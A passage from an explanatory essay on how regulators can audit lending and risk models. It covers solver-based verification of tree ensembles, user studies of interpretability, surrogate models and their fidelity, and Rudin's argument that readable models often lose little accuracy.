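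These results describe the hardest cases, and software often does much better. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) used records of 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, to train models that predict where an earthquake would make the ground slide sideways. One requirement was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. Kumar translated a GBM with 100 trees into logical formulas and gave them to a solver, a program that either finds values that meet a set of conditions or proves that none exist. Within a second, the solver found two sites that differed only in shaking, where the site with stronger shaking had the lower predicted risk.

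A second GBM, which Kumar trained with monotonic constraints, met the requirement. Proving this for the whole model took the solver 480 seconds, but checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds. Checking them separately works because the sum of the trees' outputs can't fall if none of the outputs falls, but the check is inconclusive if any of them does.

Another requirement was that the models must not predict sliding at sites that have weak shaking and are more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. The solver found a violation in the unconstrained GBM within a second, but took 22 minutes to find one in an EBM of Kumar's, even though EBMs are easier for people to read. The GBM had 2,380 leaves, while the formulas for the EBM's curves and six heatmaps had about 26,000 parts.

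When an exact answer would take too long to compute, a program can still give limits. Veritas, the program by Devos and colleagues, builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time. For each tree it has not reached, it uses the highest leaf compatible with its choices so far, so the result is never lower than the true maximum. If the reviewer looks for the largest increase in predicted risk that a higher income can cause and this upper limit is zero, she has proof that a higher income never raises the predicted risk, even if the search has not finished.

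Other tools look for narrower faults or measure how widespread faults are. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for places where a small, steady change in one input makes the output jump one way and back again, as when a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found one in a breast cancer model, and three oncologists confirmed it was an anomaly. The search is NP-complete even for trees of depth four, but their tool could usually handle up to 1,000 trees of depth eight within about an hour and a half. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, estimate the number of input regions in which changing a protected characteristic, such as sex, would change the output by more than a chosen amount. They tested ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The number of regions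 doesn't show how many people are affected, and some regions may contain no real applicants.

A regulator could therefore obtain proofs about a GBM as large as the lender's if someone states the property to check. A reviewer would ask a solver whether part-time work and a recent move together add 20 points to the predicted risk only if they already suspected it. But they could come across that rule in a short tree or a four-cell heatmap while looking for something else.

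### Do people understand what they read?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether readable models help the people who use them. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices using a model that adds up weighted inputs. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, used apartments in New York City. Some participants had a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Another group had no model. The models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour between participants who used them came from how the researchers presented the models.

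Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions best, but they followed them no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed that model's. On ordinary apartments, most participants would have made more accurate estimates by copying the model.

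The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models overvalued it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who were shown the weights could have found the cause of the error there, yet they corrected the price less than those who were shown a black box. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average produced the same result.

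The other two experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted people. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage for participants who also saw a note pointing out unusual apartments.

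These participants were pricing single apartments, not approving a model, but a reviewer could copy both remedies with little effort. Before she opens the model, she can write down whether she expects each input to raise or lower the result, and she can have a program list unusual combinations of inputs for her to try.

How well readers predict a model's output is easier to measure than how well they find its faults, but it is a poor substitute. *ReShap* (2026), for example, asked 50 participants to work out which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and then rate their trust in it. Trust ratings can also mislead. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the visible two-input model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-input black box, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence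 was not significant when the experiment was repeated.

### Can people follow only seven rules?

Rudin argues for small models by citing a limit of seven items, give or take two, which comes from research on how much people can keep in mind at once. Whether this limit applies to a model depends on what the reader is trying to do.

Finding one applicant's result takes longer with a 30-rule list than with a seven-rule list, but it requires no more memory. A reviewer also needs to know whom the 30th rule affects, which means excluding everyone who matches any of the first 29. She can use a program to count the applicants each rule decides, but she probably can't work this out in her head, even for a much shorter list.

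The apartment experiments also suggest that seven is not a safe limit. Eight inputs fall within the range of five to nine, yet participants who could see all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than those who saw no weights. The experiments tested weights rather than rules and compared only two sizes of model, so they can't establish a limit for rule lists. A regulator could estimate one by planting errors in lists of different lengths and recording how many its own reviewers found.

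### Errors that reading can reveal

The best-known example is an additive model with pair terms that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia, and it had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals treated them as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have withheld the treatment that had kept those patients alive. Any doctor who read the model could see that the asthma term lowered the estimated risk when it should have raised it.

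Kumar's unconstrained EBM contained a similar error. An engineer could see on the graph that its curve for shaking dipped at around 0.42 g (0.42 times the acceleration due to gravity), so stronger shaking reduced the predicted risk. Forcing the curve to rise throughout reduced the model's accuracy on new sites from 80.1% to 70.5%, so the dips had probably captured something about the Christchurch sites. As with asthma, a pattern that improves predictions on the existing records can be dangerous to rely on elsewhere.

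Another of the EBM's errors was much harder to see. Kumar required that the models never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep. At one site just beyond that depth, the EBM gave an 84% probability of sliding. Its groundwater term lowered the predicted risk, as it should, but other terms outweighed it, including the one for the site's distance from a free face, which was only 5 m. A reader who checked only the direction of each curve would have found nothing wrong with the one for groundwater.

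The errors in the asthma term and the shaking curve were visible because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia and engineers know what shaking does to soil. If a similar error had been in the term for an obscure blood measurement, a reader might have accepted it, or even taken it for a discovery.

### What the model doesn't show

Even a complete and readable model leaves out facts that a regulator needs, such as what the outcome in the training data measured. Angelino and colleagues present their Florida rule list as a prediction of whether someone will reoffend. Rudin prints the same list with "arrest" as the outcome. Reoffending and arrest differ because police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one. If officers patrol some districts more heavily, the list will overstate the risk for people who live there,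 and its rules won't show this. The reviewer has to find out who recorded the outcome and how.

A model also doesn't show whose records it came from. The invented lender knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it refused nearly everyone with three missed payments, that part of the curve depends on the few unusual people it chose to approve. The curve looks as solid there as elsewhere unless the developer prints the number of cases underneath. Kumar's data included only four sites that were far from a free face and had weak shaking, and the ground had not slid at any of them. The EBM still predicted sliding at one such combination of inputs. Problems with data and labels also affected the readable model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

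A reviewer can only partly identify proxies for protected characteristics by reading a model. She can see that it uses age and criminal history, but not how closely they track race. Rudin says they do track race in all the criminal justice datasets she has worked with. Suppose a lender's score adds points for a recent move, and 25% of one ethnic group have moved in the past year compared with 8% of everyone else. Members of that group will get the extra points about three times as often. The reviewer needs data on applicants' ethnicity to discover this, and the lender may not have it.

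Finally, a reviewer can't tell from reading a model how people use it. The lender's 10% limit may be a setting in another program, so a manager could lower it to 5% and refuse many more people without changing the model. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to allow for themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and argues that they would see the omission if the model were readable. Even then, a regulator would have to look at bail and parole decisions to find out whether judges were making the adjustment.

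## How is a surrogate made, and can a regulator rely on it?

Suppose the invented lender keeps its GBM and the reviewer settles for a global surrogate, here a short decision tree that imitates the GBM. A program fits the tree in the usual way, but to the GBM's outputs instead of to what borrowers later did. The leaves therefore show what the GBM predicts for different kinds of applicant, whether or not those predictions are right.

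### Building a surrogate

For the lender, the procedure has five steps:

1. The reviewer chooses the inputs. She takes 200,000 recent applications and sets half of them aside for testing. She can include people the lender refused, because she doesn't need to know whether they would have repaid.
2. She queries the black box by running every application through the GBM and recording its probability and decision.
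3. She fits a readable model to those answers, such as a tree with at most 16 leaves, using only the first 100,000 applications.
4. She measures fidelity by comparing the outputs of the two models on the other 100,000.
5. She reports where they disagree. A second small tree, which predicts whether the two models will disagree, can describe these applicants in a few questions.

The reviewer can also query the GBM about applicants who don't exist. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a program that uses queries about made-up cases to extract a decision tree from a neural network. TREPAN needs only the network's answers, so it would also work on a GBM.

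An ordinary tree program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree. Four questions split 1,000 cases into branches averaging about 60 each. TREPAN generates more cases and queries the network about them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. For a branch of applicants who earn less than £30,000 and have missed no payments, it would draw incomes below £30,000, set missed payments to zero, and pick the remaining variables at random according to how common each value is in the training data. Because it draws the variables separately, it could produce a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 40 years. The network gives an answer for this person too, and TREPAN may use one of the tree's few questions to match it.

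TREPAN always expands the branch with the highest value of

share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity within the branch)

This is the share of all cases that reach the branch and get different answers from the tree and the network. A branch stops growing when the network almost certainly gives nearly every case in it the same answer. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions. A question can combine several conditions, such as "are at least two of these three statements true?"

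They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

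TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 questions and the C4.5 tree had 155. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes two later programs that changed parts of the method. One removes unimportant inputs from the network before growing the tree, and the other keeps TREPAN's sampling but grows a CART tree.

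### Measuring fidelity

For decisions, the usual measure of fidelity is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = cases in which both models give the same decision / all cases

For probabilities and other numbers, it is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − s(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

Here f(x) is the black box's prediction for a case, s(x) is the surrogate's, and m is the black box's average prediction. The sums run over all the test cases. An R² of 1 means the two models' predictions are identical, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the average for every case. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls R² a good measure of a surrogate's fit in *Annexe 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

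Neither formula contains the real outcome, so neither measures accuracy. But agreement between two models limits how much their accuracy can differ. When the outcome is yes or no and the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the GBM is right about 90% of applicants and the surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the surrogate's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%. In Craven and Shavlik's promoter task, the network and the tree disagreed on 14.3% of cases. Their accuracy figures imply that only the network was right in just under 9% of all cases, and only the tree in just under 6%. The tree predicted the real outcome better than it predicted the network's answer, so a reviewer who looked only at the tree's accuracy would have overestimated how closely it matched the network.

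A high agreement rate can also be easy to get. If the lender refuses a fifth of its applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the GBM 80% of the time. If the lender's files contain only loans that the GBM approved, the same surrogate agrees 100% of the time.

Even a figure that reflects real similarity is an average. Suppose the reviewer's tree agrees with the GBM on 95% of the 100,000 test applicants, which leaves 5,000 decisions that the tree doesn't explain. If half of these concern a group of 4,000 people, the tree matches the GBM for only 1,500 of them, or 37.5%. Reversing the tree's answers for this group would match the GBM more often. Agreement among the other 96,000 applicants is 97.4%. If each group had its own branch, TREPAN's formula would give the two branches equal priority, because each contains half of the disagreements.

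*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in statistical models generally. When one group dominates the data, a single model fits that group and represents the minority poorly, even if the overall fit is good.

R² can also be high when a surrogate lacks a rule. If a surrogate reproduces the lender's GBM perfectly except for the part-time rule, its predictions are 20 points too low for 2% of applicants, so its average squared error is 0.02 × 20² = 8. If the GBM's predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100 and R² is 1 − 8/100 = 0.92. The agreement rate is at least 98%. The reviewer could not tell from these two figures that the rule is missing.

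### Twelve ways to summarise a random forest

The choice of readable model affects what the reviewer learns. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods of summarising a random forest. A random forest contains many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and combines their predictions by averaging or voting.

Six of the methods fit a linear regression or a single tree to the forest's predictions. Some of these trees give one prediction per leaf, while others, such as SLIM, put a small additive model in each leaf. Three more fit a weighted collection of rules to these predictions. The last three use the forest's own trees. MRT picks the most typical tree, ART builds a new tree that resembles the existing ones, and inTrees extracts rules from the branches and shortens them into a rule list.

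The researchers ran 11 simulations, 8 with numerical outcomes and 3 with categories, and repeated each one 100 times. They also used 67 public datasets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with categories. For each summary they measured how closely its predictions matched the forest's, whether it relied on the same variables, how large it was, how well it predicted the real outcome and how long it took to compute. No method did best on every aim. These had the best results on the public datasets:

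| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Use the same variables as the forest | MRT | MRT |
| Keep the summary short | ART | ART, with CTree close behind |
| Predict the real outcome | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM's predictions were the closest to the forest's on 23 of the 28 numerical datasets. It used few questions, but that count excludes the weights in its leaves, which a reviewer would also have to read. A plain linear regression was among the three closest methods on 14 datasets. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend linear regression when it performs about as well as SLIM, because it applies one set of weights to everybody.

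A summary could match the forest's predictions closely without using the same variables. In the simulations with simple additive effects, linear regression was one of the two best methods at matching the forest's predictions, but its choice of variables resembled the forest's poorly. In another simulation, only two of the 20 available variables determined the outcome. RuleFit, a rule-based method, came closest to the forest's predictions there, but its choice of variables was again not very similar to the forest's. In a simulation where the forest was trained to recognise digits from noisy data, the closest match to its predictions came from an ordinary decision tree that the researchers had included for comparison. This tree had learned from the real outcomes and had never used the forest's predictions.

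A summary could also use the same variables as the forest and still predict differently. In one simulation, 8 variables affected the outcome and 92 didn't. MRT came closest to the forest's use of variables but was the worst at matching its predictions. Its summary is one of the forest's own trees, which typically had 671 questions and used all 92 irrelevant variables, so the forest must have used them too. The summary from another method, node harvest, typically included seven of the eight relevant variables and none of the irrelevant ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues count that as a strength, which makes sense for a scientist who wants to know what affects the outcome. It would be a defect for a regulator who wants to know whether the forest uses a forbidden input, because the summary could leave that input out.

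A surrogate tree's settings can also hide a rule. For most of the trees, the researchers required each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training cases. The lender's part-time rule catches only 2% of applicants, so no tree grown under that limit could give them their own leaf. At best, it would have one leaf for all part-time workers, and a reviewer would see a small effect on a fifth of applicants instead of a severe effect on a few.

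Some comparisons are incomplete because six of the methods ran only on numerical outcomes and node harvest produced results for just 13 of the 28 numerical datasets. The researchers didn't tune the methods to each dataset, so other settings could change the rankings, and they left the stability of the explanations to future work. When the structure of the data is unknown, they advise comparing several kinds of summary and choosing the simplest stable one that isn't meaningfully worse than the rest. This usually takes little time, since typical computing times were under three minutes, although two methods exceeded a 24-hour limit on some datasets.

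### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that regulators and developers should not rely on explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A completely faithful surrogate would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original. A less faithful one is wrong in some cases, such as a tenth of them if it agrees with the original 90% of the time. Someone who can't tell whether a given explanation is correct can't know whether to trust it or the black box.

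A readable surrogate of a truly complex model is almost certainly wrong somewhere. A single tree could reproduce the lender's GBM exactly if it had a leaf for every combination of leaves that an applicant can reach in the 800 trees, but nobody could read it. A surrogate short enough to read has to leave out some of that detail. The ICO says a surrogate has to be simple enough for people to understand and complex enough to represent the original, and that it often misses interactions among many variables.

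Rudin's conclusion about trust depends more on what the reader has access to. A judge who gets only a score and an explanation can't check whether the explanation is among the tenth that are wrong, but a regulator who can query the GBM can check any application by running both models on it. She still doesn't know whether the models agree on applications that nobody has run, so she can't use the surrogate to show that the GBM has no faults.

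Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate can match a black box's outputs while using different variables. Her example is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the re-arrest score. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the effect of age is curved and a linear model fits it with a straight line, the model's race term can account for part of the resulting error, because age and race are correlated in the data. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through such correlations. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

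She also points out that a surrogate gives the reviewer two models to troubleshoot. If the lender's surrogate shows risk rising with income, the fault could be in the GBM or in the surrogate. The reviewer can find out which by taking some applications from that part of the tree, raising only the income, and running them through the GBM.

### Finding faults with a surrogate

The best reply to Rudin relies on this kind of follow-up test. Even a surrogate that is wrong elsewhere can lead a reviewer to a fault, which she can then confirm on the original model. The ICO recommends surrogates for similar purposes, to diagnose and improve models and to expose bias.

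*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for outside auditors who can't query the black box. They need only a set of past cases with the black box's scores, the real outcomes and at least some of the inputs. They train two additive models of the same form on these cases, a mimic that predicts the black box's scores and a second model that predicts the real outcomes. Each model consists of one curve per variable plus some terms for pairs of variables, so auditors can subtract one model's curve from the other's and see where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify. Confidence intervals help separate real differences from noise.

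They first tested this on models whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple score for the chance that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object and one point each for two other circumstances. Trained on 126,457 stops with 40 variables, the mimic recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other variable a weight of zero. The other model was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data had 16 variables, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

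The results for COMPAS were less certain because the mimic's predictions were typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale. A linear model and a random forest did no better, so the mimic's simplicity probably didn't cause the errors. The mimic rated people aged 18 and 19 as low risk, whereas the outcomes suggested that their risk was the highest. It also rated African Americans as higher risk than the outcomes suggested, and White people as lower risk.

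Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked variables that COMPAS uses. They tested this by checking whether the mimic and the outcome model made large errors on the same people, as they should tend to if a missing variable affects both the black box's score and the real outcome. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other black boxes. Adding 3,000 more people to the mimic's training data reduced its typical error only from 2.00 to 1.98 points, which also suggests that the data lacked variables rather than cases.

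Rudin's objection therefore applies to the COMPAS mimic. Its curve for race might reflect how COMPAS treats race, or a missing variable correlated with race. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that each difference between their two models could have several causes, and that only further tests could settle which cause is the real one. An outsider may be unable to run those tests, but a regulator can if it has the power to demand the full list of inputs and query the model.

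Unlike the solvers that check a GBM against a stated property, this method doesn't require anyone to name the fault in advance. Tan and colleagues also audited the scores that Lending Club, an online lender, gave to loans from 2007 to 2011. In the real outcomes, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The lender's scores showed the same pattern much more weakly, which could mean that the lender was slow to update its model. A reviewer might not have thought to check mortgages and year of issue together.

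### Replacing the original with the surrogate

Rudin's argument implies that a good enough surrogate makes the black box unnecessary. Some researchers build surrogates to replace the black box. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained neural networks to play simple games and control simulated machines, then extracted decision trees to do the same jobs. Each tree is a policy, meaning it chooses an action for each situation.

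The program VIPER plays using the current tree, records the situations that arise, and queries the network for the action it would choose in each. It then trains a new tree on all the situations collected, giving more weight to those where a wrong action would hurt performance most. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

Bastani and colleagues use an extreme example to show why the weights matter. The network's policy is to walk left along a line and step down at one point to collect a large reward. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at that point, but earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet reaches a reward nearly as large. The agreement rate therefore ranks the worse policy higher. A lender's surrogate could have the same problem if it matched the GBM on thousands of small loans but differed on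 a few very large ones.

In one experiment, VIPER extracted a tree that plays a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to stop a bouncing ball from getting past. The tree had 31 nodes (questions and leaves together) and played perfectly in tests. A solver then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses from any of the starting positions they had specified.

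The original network did not have this fault, which arose when the tree was trained to imitate it. The proof also covers only the tree, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether the network has other faults. If the lender checked an extracted tree this way but kept using its GBM, the regulator could not rely on the proof, because it would not cover the GBM. If the lender used the tree to make its decisions, the proof would cover the model in use, and the tree's fidelity to the GBM would no longer matter. The reviewer would then be assessing an inherently interpretable model and would want to know how accurately it predicted defaults.

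That partly answers Rudin, since it gives the black box a use during training. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees trained on the data alone. But extraction doesn't always produce something a person can read. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to play the full version of Pong perfectly, and a tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still did slightly worse than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through the deep trees VIPER produces, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that other trees offer a better balance of size and performance.

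Software is better at analyzing such trees. Bastani and colleagues calculated how much each of five situations could change before the 769-node tree gave a different action, in under three seconds each. A tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of those situations and had produced no answer for the fifth after an hour.

### Who should fit it, and on which data?

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone can manipulate explanations without changing a model's predictions, so a surrogate supplied by an interested party can mislead a reviewer. The regulator, or someone it appoints, should therefore fit the surrogate, or at least choose the test cases and measure fidelity. It needs access to the version of the GBM that is making decisions, with the data prepared the same way, and it has to repeat the work whenever the lender retrains the model.

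Recent applications are the natural starting point because they show who applies to the lender. They should include refused applications and extra cases from any small group that concerns the regulator. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 people from a group that makes up 1% of applicants, too few to measure fidelity for that group with any precision.

Real applications, unlike generated ones, can make it hard to tell which of two related variables a model uses. Suppose a lender's model uses how long applicants have lived at their current address, along with many other variables, but not their age. Young people tend to have moved recently, so a surrogate tree that starts with age and another that starts with time at the address might each agree with the model on 95% of real applicants. A reviewer who read the first tree might open an inquiry into age discrimination, while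 the second tree would give her no reason to open one.

To tell them apart, she can generate applicants whose age and time at the address vary independently, as TREPAN does. The tree that starts with age will match the model less well on these applicants. She can also change only the age in some real applications and see that the model's output stays the same. But a surrogate fitted only to generated applicants may match the model less well on real ones, so it makes more sense to fit it to real applications and use the generated ones as a check.

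The same difficulty arises whenever many small trees imitate the model about equally well. PRAXIS, the program that looks for every near-best tree, could help if it were set to predict the GBM's decisions. If some of the trees use age and others don't, the reviewer knows she can't settle the question of age by reading any one tree.

Kim and colleagues use a different check for surrogates that are weighted sums. They redraw the cases at random many times, refit the surrogate each time, and measure how much its weights change. If the weights change a lot, the reviewer shouldn't rely much on any single one. Small changes are less conclusive, because every redrawn sample keeps the correlations of the original data, so the surrogate may use the same wrong variable every time.

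A stable weight can also mislead because of the surrogate's form. Kim and colleagues prove that a linear surrogate can give zero weight to a variable that matters a great deal to the black box. This could happen if the lender's GBM predicted high risk for the youngest and oldest applicants and low risk for those in between. The best straight line through that pattern may be flat, and a reviewer who read the zero weight as "age has no effect" would be wrong.

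### When does a finding apply to the original?

If the reviewer uses the surrogate to find a possible fault and then confirms it by querying the GBM, the fault is real even if the surrogate is a poor approximation. To conclude from the surrogate that the GBM doesn't have a certain fault, she needs a limit on how much the two models can differ.

A regulator can use a random sample of applicants to put an upper limit on how often the surrogate and the original model disagree. If she tests 3,000 applicants and finds no disagreement, she can be 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of applicants like these, which could still be 100 people in 100,000. To show that the models disagree on less than 1% of a particular group, she needs to test about 300 people from that group and find no disagreements. A readable surrogate of a complicated GBM will rarely do so well, and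 she can't extend the result to applicants unlike those she sampled.

To guarantee something about every possible applicant, the regulator must know the largest gap between the two models' predictions for any applicant. Suppose the surrogate's log-odds never rise with income and never differ from the GBM's by more than 0.1. When income goes up, the GBM's log-odds could then rise by at most 0.2, from 0.1 below the surrogate's to 0.1 above. That could raise an applicant's predicted risk from 9% to 10.8%, past the lender's limit of 10%.

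Software can sometimes calculate the largest gap between the surrogate and the GBM. If the surrogate is a tree that predicts log-odds, the GBM minus the surrogate is an ensemble of 801 trees, and Veritas can bound the output of such an ensemble. But the gap will probably be large for a 16-leaf tree. If the surrogate lacks the part-time rule, for example, the gap could be as large as the rule's effect, about 1.85. A reviewer with such software would usually do better to check properties on the GBM directly and use the surrogate to decide which ones are worth checking.

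## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

Rudin thinks a lender like the invented one usually wouldn't make worse decisions if a regulator made it replace its GBM with a readable model. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as loan applications and criminal records. Once analysts have prepared such data properly, she argues, boosted trees, random forests and neural networks often predict no better than a short rule list or a logistic regression (a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes). She allows that some field might need a black box for high-stakes decisions, but had not found such a field in her own work.

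Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect the trade-off to be real sometimes. They write that regulators may need to recognise it, because complex models with superior performance could help financial institutions manage risks and serve their clients better. As a safeguard, they suggest that a bank might use complex models to calculate its capital only for certain kinds of exposure, or only above a minimum figure. They cite authorities, including the European Banking Authority, that already allow AI models for this purpose, or at least recognise that banks may be using them.

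Rudin denies that a loss is inevitable, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't claim that it is. They differ on how often to expect one.

### Why a simple model might lose nothing

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the fact that many different models often predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set, which PRAXIS looks for among trees, as every model f in a chosen class for which

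L(f) ≤ L(f*) + e

Here L is the average loss on new cases, f* is the best model in the class, and e is a margin the analyst chooses. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the best model is wrong 12% of the time, and e is 0.005. The set then contains every model that is wrong at most 12.5% of the time.

If a large share of all complex models are good, at least one simple model is likely to be among them. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models and a simpler class drawn from it at random. If 1% of the 100,000 are good, a simple class of 526 models has about a 99.5% chance of containing at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models for the same chance. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, because nobody creates simple models by drawing complex ones at random. Short trees differ systematically from GBMs,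 so the trees could all miss the same pattern.

A more realistic version assumes that the loss changes smoothly, so that two models with similar predictions have similar losses, and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. A large enough cluster of good complex models will then include a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma (2025)* restates the conclusion: there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity if there is enough noise to produce many good models and simple models can represent complex ones well enough.

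Semenova and colleagues also work out what a developer should see if the Rashomon set does contain a simple model. With probability at least 1 − d, the best simple model's error rate on n past cases is at most

L(f*) + e + √(ln(1/d) / 2n)

For 100,000 past loans and d = 0.01, the last term is about half a percentage point. If f* is wrong 12% of the time and e is 0.005, the best model in the simple class should be wrong on no more than about 13% of the past loans. A greedy program such as CART may not find that model.

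### Why noise matters

Noise, in this argument, is variation in outcomes that the inputs can't predict. Two borrowers may submit identical applications, and one of them later loses her job. The simplest way to represent this is to suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability r. A model that would otherwise be wrong with probability L is then wrong with probability

r + (1 − 2r)L

Suppose a complex model would be wrong 5% of the time and a simple one 8%. If chance reverses 20% of outcomes, their error rates become 23% and 24.8%, and the difference between them shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. If the Rashomon set includes every model within 2 points of the best one, it now includes the simple model.

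Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another way in which noise favours simple models. It has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. For right-or-wrong decisions the variance is L(1 − L), so a rise in the error rate from 5% to 23% increases it from 0.05 to 0.18.
2. Higher variance makes a model's record on past cases a less reliable guide to new ones.
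3. The developer sees that complex models do worse on cases kept aside for testing, and switches to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best, so an even simpler one may do as well.

As *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models (2024)* points out, the developer already has a simpler model by the third step.

The experiments support this account. When the researchers added noise, standard validation selected shallower CART trees and GBMs with fewer trees. On 14 datasets, the share of good models fell as they raised the maximum tree depth from one level to seven. When they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees of depth four rose on average. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their classification results count right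 and wrong decisions, and they don't yet know how to extend these results fully to losses that depend on predicted probabilities. This matters to a lender that uses those probabilities to set interest rates.

The argument is also weaker for large datasets. In the paper's formula, the main part of the possible gap between past and future performance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For a lender with 100 times as many past loans, the possible gap would be about a tenth as large, so its developers would have less reason to simplify the model.

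Nobody can measure the true Rashomon set, because it depends on future cases. Rudin and colleagues suggest testing its size indirectly by training several kinds of model, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, and checking whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the set is probably large and a similarly accurate readable model is worth looking for, though it may not exist.

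### The FICO challenge and COMPAS

In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed as well as the black boxes. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead of a black box and won the FICO Recognition Prize. The result is good evidence that credit scoring doesn't always need a black box, but it comes from a single dataset.

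In Rudin's other well-known example, the three-rule list for Broward County, Florida, has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS there. Because COMPAS isn't a machine learning model, this comparison doesn't test the list against a GBM. Rudin also cites research in which readable models predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning methods, across several definitions of re-arrest and types of crime.

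A model with many inputs can also lose accuracy through data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs roughly 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms that long will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms for the Florida list, which needs three entries. A benchmark that gives every model the same finished dataset doesn't measure this difference.

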